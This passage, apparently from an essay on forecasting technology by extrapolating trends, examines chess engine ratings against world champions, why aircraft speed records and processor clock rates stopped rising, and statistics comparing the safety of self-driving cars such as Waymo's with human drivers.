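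Strong players guessed badly in the other direction. In January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000 and said "No way", according to an account by the designers of the chess machine Deep Thought on the web page *Gary K.Kasparov*. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2,500, and a line rising 45 points a year from HiTech's 1986 rating reaches that level in 1989.

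The international master David Levy judged the timing better. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. His rating was 2,380, and a line that starts at MacHack-VI's rating and rises 45 points a year reaches that level only in about 1988. Regan records that Levy lost to Deep Thought in 1989, four games to none.

### Faster long before better

HiTech could analyse 175,000 positions a second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess*, published in 1985. A human master considers fewer than one, so the machine was more than 100,000 times faster. Yet its 1986 rating implied a score of only about seven points in a hundred games against a champion rated 2,800. Using positions per second as the measure of chess ability would therefore have dated the crossing decades too early.

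Most of those positions were not worth looking at. A player usually has between 30 and 40 legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies to each, so the number of possible continuations grows very quickly. Kurzweil points out that a very short program can play perfect chess by following every continuation to the end of the game, but he calculated that it would need 40 billion years to choose its first move. Strong players recognise patterns from earlier games and examine only the few moves that matter. According to Berliner, HiTech still searched less far ahead than players rated above 2,500, despite its speed.

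This explosion also explains why exponential growth in search produced only linear growth in rating. Chess programmers call a single move by one side a ply. If looking one ply further multiplies the work by b, then a search to depth d takes about b^d positions, and a machine that examines N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N/log b

Depth therefore grows by a fixed step each time N is multiplied by a fixed factor. Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, had the machine play against versions of itself that searched to different depths, and each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Kurzweil put b at about eight, so adding one ply takes three doublings of computing power, and each doubling adds about 67 points. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months in the 1980s, which gives 44 points a year, almost exactly the gain that Berliner had found in the tournament results.

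The agreement is slightly closer than we should expect, because better software also contributed to the gains. But it gave forecasters a reason to expect the line to continue for as long as hardware kept improving, which Whipp and Ward lacked for women's running records. It also shows that Thorstad's complaint about linear gains did not matter here, because the champion was only about six doublings ahead of HiTech.

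### Hardware against software

By 1990, experts disagreed about whether more hardware would be enough. Condon and Thompson had found that extra depth brought smaller gains beyond seven ply. After long, similar experiments with HiTech, Berliner and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, although Berliner had extended the trend to 1998 just two years earlier. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his Deep Thought teammates projected that a search of 14 or 15 ply, with some lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3,400. Regan places the strength of Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, between the two projections.

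Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, more than 1,100 times as many as HiTech. That is ten doublings, which at 67 points each should have put it above 3,000. Regan has estimated players' strength by comparing each of their moves with the judgement of a modern engine (a chess-playing program). His estimate for Deep Blue in the 1997 match is 2,850, plus or minus 190, and Moravec's chart puts it at no more than 2,750. So the returns from searching more positions had diminished. Programs stayed close to the old trend line because IBM paid for special chips, and search volume between HiTech and Deep Blue doubled about every 14 months, faster than ordinary hardware was improving. Ratings would probably have fallen below the trend if nobody had been willing to spend that much on chess.

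Better software later reduced the computation needed to play at Deep Blue's level. In 2002 the commercial program Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years before, using about 1.3% of Deep Blue's computation. With unchanged software, that reduction would have shortened the search by about two ply and lowered the rating by some 400 points, by Thompson's rule. Yet by Regan's method Deep Fritz played at 3,055, give or take 140. The two programs' margins of error overlap, so Deep Fritz may not have been stronger than Deep Blue, but it was evidently far less than 400 points weaker.

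The improvement came from searching more selectively. Older programs skipped only moves that could not change the result, so each extra ply still multiplied the work by about six. Newer programs examine the most promising moves in full and the others only briefly. They occasionally miss something, but each extra ply less than doubles the work. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast.

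In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that these two routes to better play made the year of the victory hard to predict, "but not the eventuality". He thought that with worse software, a computer would still have won later through raw computing power. He was probably right, but only because the gains from searching deeper shrank slowly. If those gains had vanished at ten ply, as Berliner's team had some reason to fear, searching past that depth on faster machines would not have improved play.

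### How firm the crossing was

One six-game match, decided by a single point, is weak evidence that the machine was better. A grandmaster whose recollections appear on the German chess site Chess Tigers was convinced that Kasparov was still much stronger in 1997 and had lost his nerve. Regan's analysis gives this some support. He estimates that Kasparov played the match at a level of 2,585, far below his peak rating of 2,851, although the margin of error, 260 points, is just wide enough to include a normal performance.

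Kasparov drew matches with two different programs in 2003. Then in 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading players, by 5.5 to 0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, by 4 to 2. The crossing came in 1997 if it means one match victory over the champion, but 2005 or 2006 is a better date if it means that the best human could no longer expect to at least draw a match with the machine. By that second definition the forecast was seven or eight years early, which would still be a good result for a trend that began in the 1960s.

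Engines have since become far stronger than any human player. Regan found a top engine rating of 3,230 in 2017, and by 2025 other computer rating lists put the top engines above 3,600. Engines earn these ratings against each other, so the figures do not convert exactly to the human scale. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from May 2014. Bobby Fischer's peak in 1972 was 2,785, so the human record rose by about 2.3 points a year over those four decades. Allowing for that rise would have delayed the forecast crossing by about six months.

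Machine progress has also slowed, and Regan gives a reason to expect a ceiling. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If today's best engine drew half its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, it would score 25%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 190 rating points. Even a perfect player could then be rated only about 190 points above the engine. Chess ratings therefore probably follow an S-curve that levels off far above the best human.

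It is difficult to tell from ratings whether training with engines has made people play better, because ratings compare players with one another. If everyone improved equally, no rating would change. Kasparov thinks that engines have changed how people play. In an essay recalled in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine*, players now care less whether a move looks right and more whether it works, and age and experience matter less. He also warns, in strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, that players who always trust the engine may understand the game less well. Kasparov is exceptionally qualified to judge, but his impressions do not measure how much human play has improved.

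### What happened to chess

Kurzweil also predicted that once a computer could beat everyone, we would think more of computers, less of ourselves or less of chess. He thought the last most likely. If he meant that people would stop treating chess as proof of intelligence, he was largely right. A reader on the site Chess Daily News quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky as saying that Deep Blue's victory was about as momentous as a bulldozer lifting more than a weightlifter.

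If he meant that people would lose interest in the game, he was wrong. Kasparov, quoted in strategy+business, says a boom began with the spread of strong training software and online play. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Registered accounts overstate the number of active players, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in many of them, so engines don't explain all of the growth. But engines clearly did not drive people away, and they may even have helped audiences, since broadcasts now show an engine's evaluation beside the board and a beginner can see at once that a grandmaster has blundered.

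Prize money at the top has not grown with the number of players. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, compared with $3 million when Kasparov played Anatoly Karpov in 1990, which is a much larger fall after inflation. Sponsors and politics have always affected these sums, so we can learn little about the effect of machines by comparing two matches. Players still earn a living from chess, even though a phone can beat them.

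Chomsky's bulldozer comparison suggests why. People kept watching weightlifting after cranes arrived because they come to see what a person can lift. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, approvingly quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that machines are better at digging ditches and lifting loads and that this "doesn't make me feel bad". Fredkin was talking about pride, however, and ditch-diggers did lose work to machines, because customers wanted a ditch and did not care who dug it. Chess audiences pay partly to see the players' effort, nerves and mistakes, which a machine cannot supply even if it plays better.

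Tournament organisers treated machines differently from human players early on. When HiTech won the Pennsylvania championship in 1988, the rules allowed it the title but not the $400 first prize. Deep Thought also could not collect prize money when it tied for first place in the tournament where it beat Larsen. The fifth premise, that value follows the measure, fails for such contests however far the ratings diverge. It holds much better for chess analysis, where a player who wants to know whether a sacrifice was sound needs only the right answer, and an engine gives a better answer than any grandmaster and is almost free.

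## Aircraft and processor speed: growth that stopped

Chess programs kept gaining rating points until they had passed the world champion. Aircraft speed records and processor clock rates also rose for decades, but then stopped rising even though forecasters had confidently predicted further growth. Both cases contradict the premise of continued growth, but in both, machines were still faster than people.

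### Airspeed records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 for crewed aircraft that could take off under their own power. Until the mid-1950s the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record by about 300 mph in one flight, equal to about 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year.

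The aircraft speed record rose by only about 120 mph between 1965 and 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 mph, according to *The Future of Aviation* (Lesiv and Maini, 2023). That record still stands. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year, it would now be above 8,600 mph.

AI Impacts treats the records as two straight lines. An exponential would have been an even worse forecast. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph in 1903, and the record doubled roughly every 12 years from then until 1976. At that pace it would now be about 41,000 mph, far above the 25,000 mph a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity.

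A forecaster extrapolating from the same series could have guessed too low or too high. Extending the slow early trend in 1955 would have given a record of less than 1,200 mph in 1976, while extending the fast trend in 1965 would have given about 3,500 mph.

### Forecasts from the speed curve

In 1953, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time, to persuade people that space flight was coming. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) wrote that, on their curve, vehicles would reach orbital velocity in late 1957 and escape velocity soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The forecast was impressive, although Stine wrote his account of it after the launch.

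Stine extended the same curve much further, from a person walking at 4 mph and running at 10, through horses, ships, trains and aircraft, to rockets. An exponential is a straight line when speed is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but Stine's curve still bent upwards because each doubling took less time than the last. Such a curve can reach infinity on a definite date. If one doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit into twenty years. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this was too conservative. From a similar curve, he predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

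He had noticed that each kind of vehicle improves rapidly and then levels off. Overall speed kept rising because a new kind always took over, and he assumed that one always would, though he admitted he had no idea how the next would work. Forecasters call a line drawn over such a series of S-curves an envelope curve. The physicist Robert Ayres was a leading defender of the method. In *Turning Point* (2006) he gives the argument he had made for continued growth, that the economy has a lot of inertia and is therefore more likely to continue past trends than to break with them.

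However, inertia does not produce the next vehicle. The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in a post to an online mailing list, dismissed Stine's curves as lines joining "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". The history of horses and trains gives little information about whether anyone will find a successor to the rocket. Speed also has a physical limit, since no vehicle can travel faster than light.

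Engineers with less extravagant ambitions were also wrong. A 1968 report from the aircraft maker LTV, summarised in the blog post *We were supposed to go this fast* (2011), projected that in the late 1980s airliners would fly at Mach 3 to 4, fighters and bombers at Mach 5 to 8, and research aircraft at Mach 12 to 16. (Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 mph at cruising height.) The post remarks that all three slowed down instead. Bold forecasts must have seemed reasonable at the time, because earlier engineers had so often expected a barrier too soon, as *Conservatives* (Clauser, 1967) complained.

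By 1980 expectations had fallen a long way. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, looked ahead to 2010 and excluded hypersonic airliners for practical reasons. Some people still expected supersonic airliners. In 1976 the president of United Airlines had predicted that his fleet would include many of them by 2026, according to Gizmodo's *United's President Predicted in 1976 the Airline Would Fly Supersonic Jets*, but United now has none.

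### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

Astral Codex Ten attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips, which move through the air faster than the aircraft, approach the speed of sound. Turbojets have no propeller, so they avoid this limit. But air entering a turbojet at very high speed heats up as it is slowed and compressed, so the engine can burn little fuel before its turbine overheats. A ramjet has no turbine, but it relies on the aircraft's motion to compress the air, so it cannot start from a standstill.

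The essay puts the last generation's limit at about 3,500 km/h, close to the SR-71's record, and says nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. It adds that a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted both facts.

Heat also affects the rest of the aircraft. Air that comes to rest against the nose reaches a temperature of about

T0 = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and M is the Mach number. At cruising height T is about 217 K, or −56°C. The nose therefore meets air at about 117°C at Mach 2 and 637°C at Mach 4. Aluminium, the usual material for airliners of the time, melts at 660°C and weakens long before that. Designers can use titanium or steel, but both make the aircraft more expensive.

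Higher speeds were possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 4,520 mph, more than twice the SR-71's record. AI Impacts' series excludes it because a bomber had to carry it into the air. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* treats the X-15 and the SR-71 as special-purpose machines and places the limit of practical flight below Mach 3.2. Cost and usefulness set that limit as much as physics did.

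Extra speed also becomes less useful as aircraft get faster, because passengers want to save time and each doubling of speed saves less of it than the one before. A 3,500-mile flight takes about 6.4 hours at 550 mph and 2.6 hours at 1,350 mph, a saving of almost four hours. Doubling the speed to 2,700 mph saves another 1.3 hours, and the next doubling saves only 39 minutes. Pietrangeli, in a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, found that speeds above Mach 7 would save little further time on flights of up to 8,000 miles. Speed could in principle keep growing exponentially, but the total time saved can never exceed the original flight time.

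### Concorde

Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, first flew in 1969 and cruised at Mach 2, or 1,350 mph, fast enough to cross the Atlantic in about three hours. But it made a loud sonic boom along its path, and people in America and Europe campaigned against the noise. As Lesiv and Maini recount, the US aviation authority banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, and other countries soon did the same. That left Concorde with little more than the Atlantic routes, which were too small a market for it to be profitable.

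Concorde's fuel costs also rose relative to those of slower aircraft. Its turbojets burned fuel in all the air they took in. The engines of a Boeing 787 use only about a ninth of their air for combustion and push the rest out behind, which needs far less fuel for the same thrust. Concorde could not use such engines because their width would cause enormous drag at supersonic speeds. Average fuel consumption in new airliners has fallen by half since 1960, so airliners improved steadily by that measure throughout the years when their speed did not increase.

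Boeing expected its 747 to end up carrying freight once passengers moved to supersonic jets. Instead the 747 became one of the world's most popular passenger aircraft, and Concorde retired in 2003. White House reports of 1985 and 1987, when Concorde was already in service, still called a long-range supersonic airliner "a great market-driven opportunity" (quoted in the National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century*, 1992).

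The market has still not produced a supersonic airliner. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, had an order from United for 15 supersonic jets when Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and the other prominent engine makers declined to take its place. The premises about growth and value are therefore less independent than they seem. A machine's score keeps rising only while somebody will pay for the next improvement, and airlines had good reason not to pay for more speed.

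### Intel's clock-rate forecasts

A processor works in time with an internal clock. The clock rate is the number of cycles per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. Slides from a lecture by the chip maker Intel (2003) list a clock rate of 108,000 cycles per second for its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, and 1.5 GHz for the Pentium 4 of November 2000. Over those 29 years, the clock rate doubled about every 2.1 years.

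In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, showed that clock rates had stalled once before, in the mid-1980s, and began rising again when the industry changed to a type of circuit called CMOS. They then rose fiftyfold in a decade. CMOS did for processors roughly what the jet engine had done for aircraft, and Intel's engineers had seen an apparent limit overcome.

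They had also seen one of their own forecasts turn out far too low. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor of the year 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz, a sixth of the Pentium 4's speed. The new forecasts were much bolder. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that in December 2000 Intel expected 10 GHz within five to ten years. Two months later Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. In a June press release, Intel (2001) announced transistors that would allow speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007.

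Starting at 1.5 GHz and extending the fiftyfold growth of the 1990s gives almost exactly the forecast for 2007. The same calculation gives more than 60 GHz for 2010, so Gelsinger had already allowed for a considerable slowdown. At a conference in Tokyo shortly before the launch of the 3 GHz Pentium 4, he lowered his 2010 figure for desktop chips to 15 GHz, according to IT World Canada. Even this was far too high. The fastest Pentium 4 that Intel sold ran at 3.8 GHz, and the fastest recent desktop processors reach only about 6 GHz, in short bursts.

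Intel quickly abandoned the goal. According to AnandTech, a website that reviewed computer hardware, the company talked in 2002 of taking the Pentium 4 design "to the 10 GHz space", but in a presentation in early 2004 it called 2005–2010 the era of multi-core processors, which have several processing units, or cores, on one chip.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

Each time a circuit on a chip switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance C at the supply voltage V. This takes energy proportional to CV². If the circuit switches in step with a clock of frequency f, its power is proportional to

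C·V²·f

For decades, smaller transistors allowed higher frequencies without more heat. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in the same proportion, the capacitance also falls to 0.7. The transistor switches faster, so the frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The power per transistor (capacitance × voltage² × frequency) falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about 0.49 of its old value. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of the old area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, run them 43% faster and produce the same heat.

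If the voltage stays the same, however, the power per transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, which is about 1, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. After five such generations, it would use 32 times as much. A desktop processor that started at 75 watts would need 2,400 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, and all that heat would have to escape from a piece of silicon the size of a fingernail.

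Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold must fall too, or the transistor becomes slow. But each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold increases the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor roughly tenfold. A chip with hundreds of millions of transistors can waste a lot of power this way, even when idle. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* shows that the 10 GHz forecast assumed a supply below one volt. Desktop processors still need more than that to reach their highest speeds.

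Intel's engineers knew about the problem when they made the forecasts. Gelsinger's paper projected that power would become "prohibitively large" if existing trends continued, and said that the industry could not go on as before. In November 2001 the head of Intel's components research named power consumption, heat and leakage as fundamental problems, according to an Intel press release. The company warned that future chips might give off as much power as a nuclear plant or the surface of the Sun, as Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reports. It still expected to ship processors of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, because it was developing new kinds of transistor to reduce power consumption.

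This weakens, but does not refute, the advice to study the mechanism behind a trend. Intel's engineers understood the mechanism as well as anyone and correctly identified what might stop the growth, but they wrongly expected to overcome it. An outsider who knew only that voltage had to keep falling would have had good reason to doubt the 20 GHz forecasts, but might have had equally good reason to doubt progress before CMOS arrived.

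The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, suggests more broadly that most of the technologies that keep doubling handle information, while those based on energy, such as transport and batteries, generally improve much more slowly. Clock rates fit this rule badly. Processors handle information, but they need energy to do it, and their clocks stopped speeding up because engineers could not remove the heat cheaply enough.

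### The trend in transistors

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Intel made a memory test chip with more than a billion of them in January 2006, and its slides show density still doubling every two years. The two measures had risen together for three decades before they separated:

| Measure | 1971 | 2000 | Gelsinger's forecast for 2010 | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 108 kHz | 1.5 GHz | 20–30 GHz | about 6 GHz |
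| Transistors | 2,300 | 42 million | 1 billion | 114 billion |

Gelsinger found that transistor counts on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years up to 2000. Counts doubled about every 1.9 years between the Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors, and the 2022 processor for which Thorstad cites 114 billion. That processor is two chips joined together, and counting only one gives a doubling time of just over two years. In a single sentence, Gelsinger forecast transistor counts too cautiously and clock rates far too optimistically.

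Manufacturers used many of the extra transistors to do more work at once. A faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, and doubling both multiplies the power by eight. Adding a second core at the old speed only doubles the power. Gelsinger also cites Pollack's rule, an observation by another Intel engineer that a new single-processor design with twice the area gives only about 1.4 times the performance. Two simpler processors in the same area can give almost twice the performance if the work can be shared between them.

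A chip's cores can easily divide the work of handling purchases from a thousand customers, but not a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one. Rapid gains in the speed of such calculations from faster clocks ended in about 2004, though the total number of calculations a chip can do in a second kept growing. Moravec stated his forecast in total instructions per second, so the end of rising clock rates did not by itself refute it.

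Any claim, made afterwards, that "the trend" in computing continued or broke deserves suspicion, because transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds levelled off, and a correct graph can support either claim. In 2000, both measures would have supported the same optimistic forecast. Forecasters need to name their measure in advance and explain why it is the one that matters for the task. Otherwise they can later choose whichever measure fits their forecast.

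### How high the ceilings were

Aircraft and processors were both far faster than people when their speeds stopped rising. Usain Bolt averaged about 23 mph when he ran 100 metres in 9.63 seconds in 2012. The first aeroplane was already faster than that, and the SR-71's record is about 94 times Bolt's speed. The gap is even larger in calculation. The 4004 carried out 50,000 instructions a second in 1971, while Moravec put a person's rate at less than one. Companies would have kept using computers for their accounts even if clock rates had never risen again after 1971.

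People who point out that aircraft speed stopped growing are right that exponential improvement can end. But a limit prevents a machine from overtaking humans only if it is below the human level, and aircraft speed levelled off far above the speed of any runner.

The same ceiling did prevent aircraft from reaching other fixed levels. The introduction to a history of hypersonic flight by Richard Hallion, a former chief historian of the US Air Force, mentions the old hope of carrying passengers from New York to Tokyo in two hours. The distance is about 6,700 miles, so the aircraft would have to average roughly 3,350 mph. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year after 1976, it would have passed that speed in about 1985. Instead, it stopped at around two-thirds of that speed. Nothing in the speed records up to 1965 indicated that the ceiling lay between a runner's speed and 3,350 mph.

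Funding for improvements may also stop at a different point when a machine is still worse than people at a paid job. Airlines lost interest in extra speed after jets had cut most of the journey time, but a machine that cannot yet replace a worker has yet to provide most of its commercial value, so its makers have a strong reason to keep paying for improvements. They may still stop short of the human level if the last improvements cost more than the wages they would save.

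## Driving: passing people on consistency

Most adults can drive across a city, but good drivers have fewer journeys that go wrong than bad drivers do. Driving is therefore a test of consistency, and human drivers set a high standard. A car that drove 999 of every 1,000 miles without a crash would still crash about 300 times as often as they do.

### How often people crash

American traffic caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016). That is one death per 92 million miles or so, or roughly a hundred lifetimes of driving at 900,000 miles each. The death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014 without improving, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Driving therefore has the stable human level that the argument requires.

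In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. This gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company with a fleet counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. Using the first makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

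All these rates are averages that include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, the death rate for everyone else is about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A machine could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober one.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, acknowledges that beating drivers at their worst would be too easy a test, and proposes a driver who behaves safely as the benchmark. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can directly calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving. Most published comparisons use all drivers as the benchmark.

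### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, discussed why self-driving took so long. He called the work a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and beyond, takes about the same amount of work.

This sounds like a description of slow progress, but it describes exponential improvement. If each nine takes T years, a failure rate that starts at F0 falls after t years to

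F0·10^(−t/T)

If each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold drop in the failure rate) takes T years, the number of miles between failures doubles every 0.3T years. The process is still long because the gap is large. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles needs five more nines to reach one failure in 100 million miles. At two years per nine, that takes a decade, even though the miles between failures double about every seven months.

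Each nine takes so much work because the remaining failures are rarer, and engineers can fix only failures they have seen or thought of. A fleet that drives a million miles a month meets a one-in-10,000-mile situation about a hundred times a month, but a one-in-ten-million-mile situation about once in ten months. Finding the failures that stand in the way of the next nine therefore takes about ten times as many miles, and the pace holds only if the fleet grows or simulation supplies the missing miles.

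Knowing about a rare situation may not be enough to make a car handle it correctly. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo said it finished installing a software fix on 17 November, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The fleet grew in the meantime, so the fix may still have helped. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

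A fleet of identical drivers can also fail all at once, whereas human drivers in the same situation would make mistakes but not all the same one. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, clusters of Waymo cars sat motionless at junctions (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*).

Other systems have much further to go. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, which puts it three nines short of an average driver.

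### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Even a car that has reached the human level needs to drive a long way before anyone can be sure of it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far. Let F be the probability that a fatal failure happens in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Now suppose that F equals the human death rate, and choose n so that this probability is only 5%. A car that does drive n miles without a death has then shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human one. Solving for n gives

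n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum. If one death occurs along the way, then by the same reasoning the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as safe as human drivers, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, demonstrating the difference would take about 5 billion miles.

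Measuring more common failures, such as injuries, takes much less driving. A car would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone to show that its injury rate is no worse than the reported human rate. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries, so nobody could yet tell whether they were safer than people.

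### The promises of the 2010s

Companies announced dates anyway. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Nissan promised in 2013 to have them on sale by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021, and in 2017 General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

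Brin's company, Waymo, came closest, opening a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, three years after his date. Nissan missed its date. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise carried paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco, but it lost its permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the next year. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car. The NHTSA inquiry of November 2026 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which gives some idea of how far the industry is from the million Musk predicted.

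One statistic made such optimism look reasonable. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the safety driver takes over. Google's cars, and later Waymo's, went about 1,200 miles between reported takeovers in 2015, 5,000 in 2016 and 11,000 in 2018. On average, the distance doubled in slightly less than a year.

But takeovers have no human level to compare against, because nobody counts how often a passenger would have taken the wheel from a human driver. A forecaster had to use human crash or death rates instead. Extending the trend from 2018 makes takeovers as rare as reported human crashes in about 2024 and as rare as road deaths in about 2031. Takeovers are not equivalent to either, because most would not have ended in a crash, let alone a death.

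Companies could also improve the figure without improving the car. They chose which streets to test on and had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and a more relaxed safety driver would intervene less often. A better method is to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators at the wheel, counting simulated collisions as well as real ones.

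### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
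| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row rests on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance has a large effect on counts this small. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 180 crashes with any injury, so the interval for the reduction in those crashes is much narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

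These intervals account for chance but not for bias in the comparison. To reduce that bias, Waymo takes the human rates from police records for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

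The human injury crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% lower in Los Angeles, a difference that a national average would have hidden.

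Most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, although the company publishes its data and peer-reviewed journals have accepted its methods. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results match Waymo's on where the biggest reductions are.

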